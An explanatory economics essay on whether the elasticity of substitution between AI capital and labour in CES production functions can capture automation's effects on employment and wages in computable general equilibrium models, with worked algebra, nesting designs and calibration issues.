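# Can an elasticity of substitution between AI capital and labour describe what automation does to jobs and wages in computable general equilibrium models?

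## What a CGE model does and what an elasticity of substitution measures

A computable general equilibrium (CGE) model is a numerical simulation of a whole economy in which prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market at once. Economists use CGE models to study changes that affect many markets, such as a tariff, a carbon tax or a cheaper technology. *Johansen's contribution to CGE modelling*, by Dixon and Rimmer, traces the method to a 1960 book by the Norwegian economist Leif Johansen. The World Bank now uses CGE models to estimate the long-run, economy-wide effects of policy reforms. AI is a newer subject for these models. *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI* (Lennox and Dixon, 2026) simulates AI's long-run effect on Australia with a model of 45 industries and 97 occupations.

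In many CGE models, the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), governs how firms choose between machines and people. When the machines are AI, σ measures how strongly firms change their mix of AI and labour as AI gets cheaper relative to workers. Whether σ can describe what automation does to jobs and wages depends on what it measures and on how much the rest of the model affects the results.

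### From one year's accounts to a new equilibrium

A CGE model starts from a social accounting matrix, a square table of the payments made in an economy during one base year. Every account has a row and a column, whether it belongs to an industry, to a factor of production (labour or capital) or to households. The row lists what the account receives and the column lists what it pays. Here is the matrix of a small invented economy:

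| Receives ↓ / Pays → | Manufacturing | Services | Labour | Capital | Households | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 0 | 10 | | | 90 | 100 |
| Services | 20 | 0 | | | 100 | 120 |
| Labour | 50 | 80 | | | | 130 |
| Capital | 30 | 30 | | | | 60 |
| Households | | | 130 | 60 | | 190 |
| Total | 100 | 120 | 130 | 60 | 190 | |

Manufacturers take in 100, of which 10 comes from service firms and 90 from households. They pay out the same 100, with 20 going to services, 50 to wages and 30 to the use of capital. Each row total equals its column total, as in double-entry bookkeeping. Sue Wing's *Computable General Equilibrium Models and Their Use in Economy-Wide Policy Analysis* shows that this balance expresses the conditions of general equilibrium. Markets clear, because buyers absorb everything that firms produce. Firms make zero profit, because the value of their output equals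 the cost of their inputs, including the return on capital. Households spend all they earn, with saving counted as spending.

The matrix does not describe how firms and households behave, so the modeller has to add assumptions about this. Firms choose the cheapest combination of inputs that their production function allows, and households choose the basket they like best within their income. The modeller then sets every base-year price to one, so that 50 in wages counts as 50 units of labour, and picks the weights in the functions so that the model reproduces the matrix. The elasticities usually have to come from another source, because data from a single year show what firms bought at one set of prices, not what they would have bought at another. Sue Wing notes that, outside two special cases, the modeller must assume values for the elasticities because there are more parameters than equations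 to determine them.

Solving the model means finding prices that satisfy all the conditions together. The invented economy has seven unknowns: two output levels, two goods prices, the wage, the rental price of capital and household income. Only relative prices matter, so the modeller fixes one price, called the numeraire, and measures the others against it. The equations are nonlinear and can rarely be solved on paper, so a computer starts from a guess, solves straight-line approximations of the equations, moves some way towards that solution and repeats. It stops when the gaps between supply and demand, and any profits, fall below a set tolerance. *An iterative method for solving CGE models*, from Australia's Productivity Commission, sets out a simpler search that resembles an auction, trying one price after another until supply matches demand.

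The first run should reproduce the base-year data. The modeller then applies a "shock", such as a change in a tax rate or the price of AI, solves the model again and compares the two equilibria. A comparative-static model such as Lennox and Dixon's gives only this comparison. It does not show the years in between, or the workers who lose a job and look for another during that time.

Sue Wing grants that there is some truth in the long-standing criticism that CGE models are black boxes, but argues that their core algebra is simple and that a patient reader can trace a result to its source. This is largely right for σ, because its role in the algebra is easy to isolate. The value of σ can also affect whether the model has only one equilibrium. Sue Wing cites a 1991 proof by Andreu Mas-Colell that, without taxes or other distortions, an economy built from constant-elasticity functions has a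 unique equilibrium if every elasticity is at least one. If any elasticity is below one, uniqueness is no longer guaranteed, but most modellers proceed as if the solution they found were the only one.

### The CES function

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is older than CGE models. *What determines the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor?* (Knoblach and Stöckl, 2019) traces it to John Hicks, who introduced it in 1932 while studying how a larger supply of capital or labour changes the division of income. Joan Robinson independently gave a definition in 1933 that is easier to picture. In her version, σ is the percentage change in the ratio in which a firm uses two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent and output stays constant. The two definitions are equivalent when there are only two inputs, competition is perfect and doubling both inputs doubles output.

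For decades economists mostly worked with the Cobb–Douglas function, which forces σ to equal one. Data on individual industries often did not fit. In 1961 Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow published a function that allows any constant value, a collaboration that *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020) reconstructs from archives. CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution. With K for AI capital and L for labour, the function is

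Y = γ [δ K^ρ + (1 − δ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is output, γ is overall efficiency and δ, the share parameter, is the weight on AI. If r is the rental price of AI capital and w the wage, the lowest possible cost of one unit of output is

c = (1/γ) [δ^σ r^(1−σ) + (1 − δ)^σ w^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ)).

Rutherford (1995), in *Constant Elasticity of Substitution Functions*, gives both formulas in a set of notes for CGE modellers, together with the input demands that follow from them. Dividing the demand for AI by the demand for labour yields

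K/L = (δ/(1 − δ))^σ × (w/r)^σ,

and multiplying both sides by r/w turns quantities into spending:

rK/(wL) = (δ/(1 − δ))^σ × (w/r)^(σ−1).

*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) applies these two relations to AI capital and labour. CGE models used in practice have more than two inputs and place one such function inside another, but two inputs are enough to show the effect of σ.

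### When AI halves in price

If the price of AI halves relative to the wage, the ratio of AI to labour rises by a factor of 2^σ, and the ratio of spending on AI to spending on labour changes by a factor of 2^(σ−1). The table shows the results for an activity that initially spends 10 percent of its costs on AI and 90 percent on labour, with the wage unchanged.

| σ | AI-to-labour ratio | AI spending relative to labour spending | AI share of cost (from 10%) | Cost per unit of output | Labour per unit of output |
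|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 1 | × 0.5 | 5.3% | −5.0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | 7.3% | −5.8% | −2.9% |
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 | 10% | −6.7% | −6.7% |
| 2 | × 4 | × 2 | 18.2% | −9.1% | −17.4% |

When the price of AI falls, firms use more AI per worker. At σ = 0.5 the increase in quantity is too small to offset the lower price, so AI's share of cost shrinks. At σ = 1 the two effects cancel and the share stays the same. At σ = 2 the increase in quantity more than offsets the lower price, so AI's share grows. Economists call the inputs gross complements when σ is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one.

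When AI becomes cheaper, labour per unit of output falls at every σ above zero, as the last column shows. The word "complements" misleads many readers because it suggests that firms will want more workers for the job. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a paper on AI and labour demand, makes the same point about improving AI capability. When σ is above one, labour's share of cost also falls, and it is more plausible that substitution outweighs any growth in output.

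The CES function has three familiar limiting cases. As σ approaches zero, it becomes the Leontief function, in which inputs are used in fixed proportions, such as one driver to one truck. At σ = 1 it becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, in which each input's share of value is fixed instead (van der Mensbrugghe 2019). As σ grows without limit, the inputs become perfect substitutes. The firm then buys only whichever input does the work more cheaply, so a very small price change can move a whole activity from people to machines.

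Knoblach and Stöckl point out that production is possible with only one input when σ exceeds one, but needs both when σ is below one and the inputs are gross complements. If the activity in the table keeps the same workforce and gets a hundred times as much AI, its output rises by 11 percent if σ is 0.5, by 58 percent if σ is 1 and by 261 percent if σ is 2. The 11 percent rise is close to the maximum that any amount of AI could achieve when σ is 0.5. A modeller who chooses 0.5 rather than 2 therefore assumes that the activity cannot do without human labour.

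### Curvature, rate and shift

People often use "substitution" for things that σ does not measure. The distinctions are easiest to see on an isoquant, the curve of all combinations of AI and labour that yield the same output.

The slope of the curve at any point is the amount of labour that one more unit of AI can replace while output stays the same. For the CES function it equals (δ/(1 − δ)) × (L/K)^(1/σ). A cost-minimising firm keeps adding AI until the slope equals the price ratio r/w. At that point the last dollar spent on AI saves one dollar of labour, whether σ is 0.5 or 5.

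As a firm uses more AI relative to labour, each further unit of AI releases less labour, and σ describes how quickly that amount falls. If the firm doubles its ratio of AI to labour, the next unit of AI releases a quarter as much labour as before at σ = 0.5, half as much at σ = 1, and about 71 percent as much at σ = 2. When a company reports that each dollar spent on AI saved three dollars in wages, it is comparing two sums of money. This is not an elasticity of three, because σ compares a proportional change in quantities with a proportional change in prices. A cost-minimising firm would not leave a three-for-one trade unused for long, so the figure probably means that the firm is still adjusting or that the technology has just changed.

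Technological change alters the production function itself. Feder (2025), in *Disentangling neutral, directional, and complementarity effects of technological change*, separates three forms of this change. The isoquant can move towards the origin, so that the same output needs less of both inputs. It can rotate, so that firms prefer more capital at unchanged prices. Its curvature can also change, which changes σ. Feder allowed all three to vary in data on capital and labour for 32 OECD countries from 1994 to 2019, and found that rotation made the largest positive contribution to GDP in nearly all of them. The method is a form of accounting and does not establish what caused the changes, but the results give little support for holding the function constant for twenty years while AI spreads.

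Confusing a shift in the production function with a movement along its curve gives the wrong σ. Suppose the price of AI relative to labour halves over some years and firms double their ratio of AI to labour. If the function did not change, σ is 1. If it also shifted towards AI, by enough to raise the ratio 41 percent at constant prices, σ is 0.5. The observed prices and quantities are the same in both cases.

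Some improvements in technology can be modelled as price cuts. In *Execution and Evaluation*, capability enters as a multiplier on the AI input, so doubling an AI system's productivity at the same price has the same effect as halving its price. The modeller can then use σ to calculate how the improvement changes the mix of AI and labour, as with any other price cut. This works only for tasks that AI already performs, because a task that AI could not do at any price last year has no earlier price to compare with.

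### Which outcomes σ could determine

For a given change in the price of AI relative to labour, the elasticity of substitution (σ) alone determines how the AI-to-labour ratio and relative spending on the two change. Calculating unit cost and labour per unit of output also requires the base-year cost share, and calculating jobs and wages requires more information still.

Employment in an industry is labour per unit of output times output, and output depends on how customers respond to a lower price. If a one percent price cut raises sales by η percent and the wage does not change, employment in the industry falls when σ is larger than η and rises when σ is smaller. In the σ = 2 row of the table, the price falls by 9 percent, and sales would have to grow by 21 percent to keep employment from falling. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that the production-function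 approaches it surveys leave out this demand side. A CGE model includes it, but through parameters other than σ.

In a two-input model with fixed technology, competition and constant returns, a larger stock of AI raises the wage for any positive, finite σ. This follows from Hicks's original formula, σ = (F_K × F_L)/(F_KL × Y), where Y is output, F_K and F_L are the extra output from one more unit of AI or of labour, and F_KL measures how much an increase in AI raises the extra output from a worker. Since the other terms are positive, F_KL must be positive too, so more AI raises a worker's extra output, which under competition sets the wage. To get a lower wage, the modeller has to add something else, such as a third input, several kinds of worker or a shift in the production function.

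*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) adds ordinary capital as the third input. More AI then lowers labour's share of income whenever σ exceeds 1, but in the paper's calibration it lowers the wage only when σ exceeds about 3.03. Between those values, more AI raises wages but lowers labour's share. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that a competitive economy with constant returns has a labour share at which wages are highest, and that this share depends only on the amount of capital per worker. As long as labour's actual share is above that level, further automation raises wages and lowers the share. Evidence that σ exceeds 1 would therefore show how AI affects the division of income, but rather little about how it affects wages.

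Total employment depends on the closure, the modeller's choice of what adjusts and what stays fixed. Lennox and Dixon's model of Australia has a fixed number of people, who each supply one unit of labour, and no unemployment. In their main simulation, real GDP rises by 29.8 percent and workers move between occupations, but total employment cannot fall, whatever the elasticities. In a model with rigid wages, the same σ could produce unemployment. Lennox and Dixon's sensitivity tests also show that varying the conventional substitution elasticities mattered less than varying how AI's productivity gains are spread across tasks. A distribution with more very large gains roughly doubled the effect on GDP. These tests cover only one model of one country, but they suggest that σ alone is a weak basis for a forecast. Bontadini and colleagues, who approach the question through measurement, similarly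 conclude that even a well-estimated σ does not determine the gain in output, because the gain depends on whether AI does the tasks that hold production back and on how far firms have reorganised around it.

The elasticity also depends on whether it is measured for a firm, an industry or the whole economy. Knoblach and Stöckl distinguish the technical elasticity inside a firm or industry from the value economists usually estimate, which also reflects institutions and shifts in consumer spending between products. A CGE model already represents shifts in spending between industries, so putting an economy-wide estimate into each industry's production function would count part of this effect twice.

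For a given activity, with technology held fixed, does a single value of σ describe how firms change their mix of AI and labour as relative prices change, and can anyone measure it? If such a value exists, how much of the change in employment and wages follows from it, and how much from product demand, labour supply, the other inputs and changes in what AI can do?

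## Where AI enters the production function

When AI and labour are the only inputs, one elasticity covers the only pair. Most models also have buildings, machinery, energy and more than one kind of worker, and five inputs already make ten pairs. Few data sets could support ten separate estimates, so modellers group the inputs in nests. One CES function combines two inputs into a composite, and another combines that composite with a third input. From here on, A is AI capital, L is labour and K is physical capital, meaning buildings and machines. A nest of AI and labour, with equal weights for simplicity, looks like this:

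H = [L^ρ + A^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y = [αK^η + (1 − α)H^η]^(1/η)

H is the composite. As before, the exponents are ρ = 1 − 1/σ_inner for the inner function and η = 1 − 1/σ_outer for the outer one. The modeller chooses which inputs share a nest before fitting the model to data, and that choice can determine whether cheaper AI raises or lowers demand for a group of workers.

### What a nest rules out

Every nest imposes a restriction called separability. In the function above, the mix of AI and labour depends only on the wage and the price of AI. The price of machinery can affect how much of the composite a firm uses, but not the proportions of AI and labour in it, so AI and labour must be equally good substitutes for physical capital. The function cannot represent a firm that replaces its clerks, but not its AI systems, when warehouse robots become cheaper.

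Energy modellers faced the question of where an input should enter the production function long before AI. In *An investigation of issues relating to where energy should enter the production function*, Lecca, Swales and Turner (2010) note that CGE modellers often vary their elasticities to check their results but rarely vary how inputs are nested. They raised export demand for Scottish energy by 10 percent in two versions of a model of Scotland, one that nested energy with materials and one that nested it with capital. With every elasticity set to 0.6, the two versions gave identical results, because nests with equal elasticities collapse into a single function. The choice of nest also made no difference in the long run, because prices returned to their starting level.

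The choice of nest mattered in the short run when the elasticities were unequal. Lecca and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of elasticities between 0.2 and 1.2. The response of industrial energy use varied nearly twice as much when energy shared a nest with capital (a standard deviation of 0.31, against 0.17 when it did not), while the response of GDP varied about equally in both versions. Cheaper AI is a lasting change in relative prices, so in an AI model the choice of nest also matters in the long run, unless the elasticities are equal.

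### Designs in use

The simplest nested design pairs AI with all labour. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* does this with σ_inner = 2 and a Cobb–Douglas outer function:

Y = K^α [L^ρ + (φA)^ρ]^((1−α)/ρ)

Here φ is the productivity of AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of developing economies, uses the same structure, with imported AI and formally employed workers in the inner nest. The paper defends the outer Cobb–Douglas function because it keeps physical capital's share of income constant, and cites a 2014 study by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman as long-run evidence. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* cites the same study for a long decline in labour's share, so the study is weak evidence for a constant capital share. The design also treats labour as one input, so cheaper AI cuts the hours of lawyers and cleaners in the same proportion.

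Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, separate workers by education. With C for college-educated labour, N for other labour, E for equipment and S for structures, and leaving out general productivity, their function has three steps:

M = [ξC^γ + (1 − ξ)E^γ]^(1/γ)

B = [μM^λ + (1 − μ)A^λ]^(1/λ)

Y = S^a [N^φ + B^φ]^(b/φ)

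In this function φ is an exponent, not AI productivity. The function combines college-educated workers with equipment, then adds AI to that composite, and the result substitutes for workers who have no degree. Separability now requires AI to substitute for graduates as well as it does for the equipment they use, or to complement both equally. The paper's general version also lets AI and equipment work directly with less educated workers. Luduvice and Pinheiro drop both links before estimating, following a study from 2000 that found no independent role for equipment among those workers. That finding predates modern AI. A chatbot may do much of the same work as a call-centre agent without a degree, but in the restricted function AI affects that agent only through the outer elasticity.

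A modeller can also avoid nests. Toledo and Montes-Rojas (2026), in *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation*, put physical capital, labour and AI capital side by side in one CES function. Without its productivity terms it is

Y = [α_K^(1/σ) K^((σ−1)/σ) + α_L^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ) + α_A^(1/σ) A^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The paper calls this a nested function, but it has one level and one elasticity, which the two economists set at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Raising that elasticity makes AI a closer substitute for labour, but it also makes machinery a closer substitute for both. Powell and Rimmer (1998), in *The Nested Binary CES Composite Production Function*, describe the odd result that when energy becomes more expensive and output stays constant, firms increase labour and capital by the same percentage. Likewise, at constant output, cheaper AI would reduce a law firm's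 use of lawyers and office space by the same percentage.

These designs treat AI as capital that the firm owns or rents. Many firms instead buy AI as a service. Asai and Takayanagi (2026), in *AI Development, Energy Markets, and Macroeconomy*, add an AI industry to a model of Japan. It makes AI services X from energy and its own capital, and other firms combine those services with labour:

X = φ[E^κ + K_AI^κ]^(1/κ)

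H = [L^ρ + X^ρ]^(1/ρ)

E now stands for energy. An outer function combines H with physical capital, as in the first design. The price of AI now depends on energy and capital costs instead of being assumed. When AI productivity rises a hundredfold, GDP grows to 2.5 times its initial level and energy becomes nearly seven times as expensive. The inner elasticity of 2.05 comes from research on robots in Japan, and the outer one, 0.9, comes from estimates for capital and labour. Raising the inner elasticity to 2.15 doubles the response of energy prices, and no study of robots could estimate the elasticity for AI nearly precisely enough to distinguish between the two values.

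*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) goes to the limit and makes AI output a perfect substitute for one type of worker. Its AI industry employs both replaceable workers, at wage w_S, and complementary ones, at wage w_C. As long as firms use AI and replaceable workers side by side, the two must cost the same, so w_S equals the unit cost of AI. If c is the AI industry's cost function and A_a its productivity, dividing both sides by w_S gives

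1 = c(1, w_C/w_S)/A_a.

The productivity of the AI industry therefore determines the wage ratio, and higher productivity widens the wage gap. Labour supply and the elasticities in the rest of the economy do not affect the ratio.

Treating AI as a service can also rule out substitution between AI and labour by accident. Powell and Rimmer note that models in the Australian ORANI family by default allow no substitution between materials (including energy) and the primary factors, labour and capital. A modeller who records AI subscriptions as purchased inputs and keeps that default sets the elasticity between AI and labour to zero. The same software could then replace workers in a firm that runs it on its own servers but not in a firm that subscribes to it.

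### Substitution when output is constant

When AI and labour are the only two inputs, cheaper AI always reduces labour per unit of output if σ is above zero, but with a third input, cheaper AI can raise it. The usual measure of how two inputs are related is the Allen elasticity, which is positive for substitutes and negative for complements. It is the percentage change in the use of one input when the price of another rises by one percent, with output and other prices constant, divided by the share of total cost that goes to the input whose price rose.

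Kazuo Sato extended the CES function to two levels in 1967, and the Allen elasticity for two inputs in the same nest follows in a few steps. Suppose the price of AI changes by a small percentage p. Let s be AI's share of the nest's cost and θ the nest's share of total cost. The composite's price changes by sp and the firm's unit cost by θsp. The firm responds by changing its use of the composite by

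−σ_outer (sp − θsp) = −σ_outer (1 − θ)sp.

Inside the nest, labour changes relative to the composite by σ_inner × sp. Adding the two gives the total change in labour:

[σ_inner − (1 − θ)σ_outer] sp.

Dividing by p and by AI's share of total cost, θs, yields Sato's result:

σ_AL = σ_outer + (σ_inner − σ_outer)/θ.

The Allen elasticity between AI and an input outside the nest is σ_outer. McDougall (2009), in *Elasticities of Substitution in Nested CES Systems*, derives the formula for any number of levels. Each function between final output and the nest that the two inputs share adds a term.

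Luduvice and Pinheiro's estimates for the United States are close to σ_inner = 0.9 and σ_outer = 2.7. With these values and a nest that accounts for half of all cost, the Allen elasticity is 2.7 − 1.8/0.5 = −0.9 between AI and the labour in its nest, and 2.7 between AI and the labour outside it. If AI makes up 1 percent of total cost and its price halves, firms producing the same output at the same wages employ about 0.6 percent more workers inside the nest and about 1.9 percent fewer outside it. Cheaper AI lowers the cost of what the nest produces, so firms use more of the nest's output and less outside labour. This raises employment inside the nest by more than the substitution of AI for labour there reduces it.

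This result depends on both elasticities and on the nest's cost share. In Luduvice and Pinheiro's calibrated economy, the nest accounts for about 0.6 of the cost of all inputs other than structures, which would bring the Allen elasticity to about −0.3. With a share above two-thirds, it would be positive. Because the outer elasticity is above one, the nest's share grows during a simulation as AI gets cheaper, and the Allen elasticity moves from −0.9 towards zero even though neither parameter has changed.

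### When more AI raises wages

AI's effect on wages is a separate question from its effect on employment at constant output. In the earlier nest of AI and all labour, if the stock of AI grows by 1 percent while labour and physical capital stay fixed, the composite H grows by s percent, where s is again AI's share of H's cost. Under competition, the wage equals what one more worker adds to H times what one more unit of H adds to output.

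The first of these rises by s/σ_inner percent, because labour has become scarcer relative to AI. The second falls by s × s_K/σ_outer percent, where s_K is physical capital's share of income, because each unit of the composite has less physical capital to work with. The wage therefore changes by

s(1/σ_inner − s_K/σ_outer) percent,

and it rises if

σ_outer > σ_inner × s_K.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* proves this condition, which generalises the paper's Cobb–Douglas case. With σ_inner = 2 and a capital share of one third, σ_outer must exceed about 0.67. The table applies the formula to a 10 percent increase in AI, assuming that AI makes up 20 percent of the composite's cost and physical capital accounts for one third of income.

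| Change in the wage | σ_outer = 0.5 | σ_outer = 1 | σ_outer = 2 | σ_outer = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ_inner = 0.5 | +2.7% | +3.3% | +3.7% | +3.8% |
| σ_inner = 1 | +0.7% | +1.3% | +1.7% | +1.8% |
| σ_inner = 2 | −0.3% | +0.3% | +0.7% | +0.8% |
| σ_inner = 4 | −0.8% | −0.2% | +0.2% | +0.3% |

Wages fall only when AI easily replaces labour and physical capital does not easily replace the combination of AI and labour. Work by AI and people then becomes abundant relative to the buildings and machines it needs. This condition applies while physical capital is fixed, and applies less strictly once investors can add more.

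Sato's formula gives a much stricter condition for AI and labour to be complements at constant output. In the same nest, σ_outer must exceed σ_inner/s_K, which is 6 in this example. When σ_outer is between 0.67 and 6, cheaper AI reduces the number of workers firms need to produce the same output, yet a larger stock of AI raises the wage. Two researchers studying the same economy could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about AI's effect on labour if one measures hours saved per task and the other measures pay.

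On the diagonal of the table, the two elasticities are equal, so the function has a single level and the wage always rises. A modeller who uses this function has ruled out a fall in wages from AI accumulation before seeing any data. *The Future of Work and Capital* (Stiefenhofer, 2025) uses a single-level function and concludes that wages collapse to zero as the capital embodying artificial general intelligence accumulates, but its equations imply the opposite. If σ is above one, then once that capital dominates production, the output added by one more worker is proportional to the capital stock raised to the power 1/σ, so the wage grows without limit. If σ is below one, the wage levels off at a positive value. Labour's share of income does go to zero, but only if σ is above one.

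*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* discusses two other functional forms that also fix the sign of AI's effect on the wage. More AI always lowers the wage if AI is a perfect substitute for labour, as in K^α(L + φA)^(1−α), and always raises it if AI multiplies labour, as in K^α(φAL)^(1−α).

The paper argues that its result is robust because most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour lie between 0.4 and 0.7, well below the inner value at which wages would start to fall. But those estimates come from ordinary capital, so they are at least as relevant to the outer elasticity. With an outer value of 0.5 and the paper's inner value of 2, the wage falls. The paper acknowledges that only the upper part of the empirical range passes the test, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that only an implausible elasticity could reverse the sign.

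With two kinds of worker, the nest also determines whose wage rises more. In Luduvice and Pinheiro's function, a 1 percent increase in AI with all other inputs fixed changes the graduate wage relative to the non-graduate wage by s(1/σ_inner − 1/σ_outer) percent. The relative graduate wage therefore rises whenever the inner elasticity is smaller than the outer one. With an inner elasticity of 0.9 and an outer elasticity of 2.7, both wages rise, but the graduate wage rises more.

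### Choosing between nests

Modellers often rely on convention. *Energy-Extended CES Aggregate Production*, a review of production functions that include energy, quotes a rule based on introspection that inner elasticities should be substantially higher than outer ones. The reasoning is that a nest should group similar inputs. But if σ_inner is at least as large as σ_outer, Sato's formula cannot give a negative number, so AI and the workers in its nest cannot be complements at constant output. Luduvice and Pinheiro's estimates break the rule, and they could not have found that AI complements graduates if they had imposed it.

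In principle, data could distinguish between the designs, because under each one certain ratios stay the same when AI gets cheaper, as long as wages and other prices do not change.

| Design | What cheaper AI cannot change |
|---|---|
| AI nested with all labour | Graduates relative to other workers |
| AI nested with graduates and equipment | Graduates relative to equipment |
| Single level | Any ratio of inputs other than AI |
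| AI service in fixed proportions | Labour per unit of output |

The predicted changes are small while AI is a small share of costs. In the example above, halving AI's price raised the ratio of graduates to other workers by about 2.5 percent. While AI prices were falling, the number of graduates, their pay and the mix of industries also changed, and any of these changes could hide a shift of that size or be mistaken for one.

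Luduvice and Pinheiro test their specification by using more conditions than they have parameters to estimate and checking whether the surplus conditions are consistent with the data. The test does not reject the model (p = 0.43), which is reassuring about the fit, but a different nest might also pass, and the conditions specific to AI cover only the years from 2013. A stronger test would estimate alternative nests on the same data and compare how well they predict years left out of the estimation. Lecca and colleagues recommend estimating the structure together with the elasticities, sector by sector.

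A more flexible function would reduce the dependence on a single nest. Powell and Rimmer split each of three inputs into two notional parts, pair the parts in three small nests, one for each pair of inputs, and combine the nests in fixed proportions. All three pairwise elasticities can then differ, but the function needs nine parameters instead of four. In task models, the grouping instead follows from which tasks AI can do.

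Even the flexible function does not keep every elasticity constant. Powell and Rimmer held the elasticities inside the small nests fixed and raised the price of energy, starting from an overall elasticity of 1.28 between capital and labour. Doubling the price raised the overall elasticity to 1.33, and a hundredfold increase raised it to 4.66. The modeller can instead hold the overall elasticities constant, but then the ones inside the nests have to change. The choice hardly matters for a modest carbon tax, but it could matter a great deal in a simulation like Asai and Takayanagi's, where AI productivity rises a hundredfold. Powell and Rimmer found little guidance in theory or econometric evidence on how far such elasticities should be allowed to vary.

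## Fitting the model to base-year data when AI is still a small cost

A production function needs a weight for each input, however the inputs are nested, and CGE modellers take these weights from one year of accounts. Most industries spent little on AI in any year for which accounts exist, so AI's weight is small and hard to measure. When the modeller then simulates an economy in which AI is many times cheaper, the results can depend heavily on that weight.

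### From one year's spending to a production function

Suppose an activity spends 1 on AI and 99 on labour in the base year, and the modeller sets both prices to one. In the CES function given earlier, the weight δ on AI must satisfy δ/(1 − δ) = (1/99)^(1/σ). This makes δ about 0.01 percent if σ is 0.5, 1 percent if σ is 1 and 9 percent if σ is 2. If the modeller changes σ without recalculating δ, the model therefore no longer reproduces the base year.

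Rutherford recommends the calibrated share form, which avoids this problem. A bar marks a base-year value, and θ now stands for AI's share of base-year cost:

Y = Ȳ [θ(A/Ā)^ρ + (1 − θ)(L/L̄)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

c = c̄ [θ(r/r̄)^(1−σ) + (1 − θ)(w/w̄)^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

L = L̄ × (Y/Ȳ) × [(c/c̄) × (w̄/w)]^σ

The first line is output, the second is the cost of a unit of output, and the third is the demand for labour. To calibrate them, the modeller reads the activity's spending from its column in the social accounting matrix and divides the spending on AI by the total, which gives θ = 0.01. The modeller takes σ from an outside study, then checks the calibration by entering the base-year prices. Every ratio then equals one, and the formulas return the base-year cost and inputs for any σ, so a perfect fit to the base year is not evidence that the chosen σ is right.

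Only spending matters at this stage because, as van der Mensbrugghe notes, the levels of prices and volumes are irrelevant to the calibration of a standard CES function. Two activities that spent the same share of their costs on AI have the same θ, even if one bought a single expensive system and the other bought a hundred cheap ones. An error in an AI price index therefore does not affect θ, but it does affect the size of the price cut that the modeller simulates afterwards.

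### A 90 percent price cut

The table applies these formulas to a 90 percent fall in the price of AI, with the wage unchanged and AI starting at 1 percent of cost.

| σ | AI share of cost (from 1%) | Cost per unit of output | Labour per unit of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | −1.4% | −0.7% |
| 1 | 1% | −2.3% | −2.3% |
| 2 | 9% | −8% | −16% |
| 4 | 91% | −55% | −96% |

If AI accounts for a share θ = 0.01 of base-year cost and the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5, even free AI would cut cost by only 2 percent. When σ is below one, the AI term in the cost formula falls to zero as the price of AI does, so cost cannot fall below (1 − θ)^(1/(1−σ)) of its original level, which here is 0.99² = 0.98. With σ = 0.9, the largest possible saving is just under 10 percent. Combining a small base-year share with a σ below one therefore limits how much AI can save, however good or cheap it becomes.

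When σ is above one there is no such limit, but it can take a very large price cut to raise a small share much. For AI to go from 0.1 percent of cost to 10 percent, its price has to fall by 99.1 percent at σ = 2 and by 99.99 percent at σ = 1.5.

The effect of an error in θ depends on σ. If AI's true share is 2 percent instead of 1, the saving roughly doubles, to 2.7 percent, at σ = 0.5, but rises only from 55 to 64 percent at σ = 4. When σ is high, a wrong share mostly shifts the timing. For example, if σ is 2 and AI's price falls by 27 percent a year relative to wages, AI's share of an activity's cost rises from 1 percent to 50 percent in about 15 years. If the share starts at 2 percent, it reaches 50 percent about two years sooner.

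If an activity bought no AI in the base year, its AI share is zero, so AI drops out of the formulas and no price cut can lead the activity to buy any. This is most misleading when σ exceeds one, because firms can then produce without AI, and a zero in the accounts may only mean that AI was too expensive. The CES function cannot represent a firm that buys no AI because of its price. By the slope formula given earlier, the amount of labour that an extra unit of AI replaces grows without limit as the firm's use of AI approaches zero. A firm with any positive weight on AI therefore buys some at any finite price, and only a weight of zero can reproduce a zero purchase. The example programs in Rutherford's notes stop with an error message if any share is zero. A modeller who wants an unused technology to become active later has to add it separately, as a latent technology.

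### The same problem in trade and energy models

Trade modellers know this problem as "small shares stay small". In their models, a CES function combines imports from different countries, with weights set from base-year trade. Suppose a high tariff limits a country to 0.1 percent of another country's imports, and abolishing the tariff lowers the price of its goods by 20 percent. With a substitution elasticity of 5, its share rises to only 0.24 percent, even if it could be one of the cheapest suppliers. Kuiper and van Tongeren (2006), in *Using gravity to move Armington*, trace the problem to these weights, called share parameters, which modellers then leave unchanged. Philippidis, Resano and Sanjuán (2014), in *Shifting Armington trade preferences*, find the same bias in many multi-region CGE studies.

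*An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models* (Kehoe 2003) compared three prominent models' predictions for the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) with what happened and found that they had drastically underestimated the agreement's effect on trade. In the Dallas Fed's *NAFTA at 20*, Kehoe links the failure to goods that the countries had traded little or not at all before the agreement, whose growth the models of the time did not account for.

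Kuiper and van Tongeren review the usual remedies. Replacing zeros with small numbers does not produce sizeable responses in practice. Raising the elasticity increases the response of every supplier, including the large ones. In an AI model, a σ high enough for construction firms to start adopting AI could make software firms replace nearly all their staff. Another remedy is to give small suppliers a higher elasticity. In a study of trade in services, this made small flows grow unrealistically, because their response stayed strong after they had become large. Making the elasticity depend on the current share corrected this.

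The choice of function can also determine the result. Kuiper and van Tongeren describe a study of French cereals in which tariff cuts had almost no effect when foreign wheat was modelled as an imperfect substitute for French wheat, but a substantial effect when the two were modelled as perfect substitutes.

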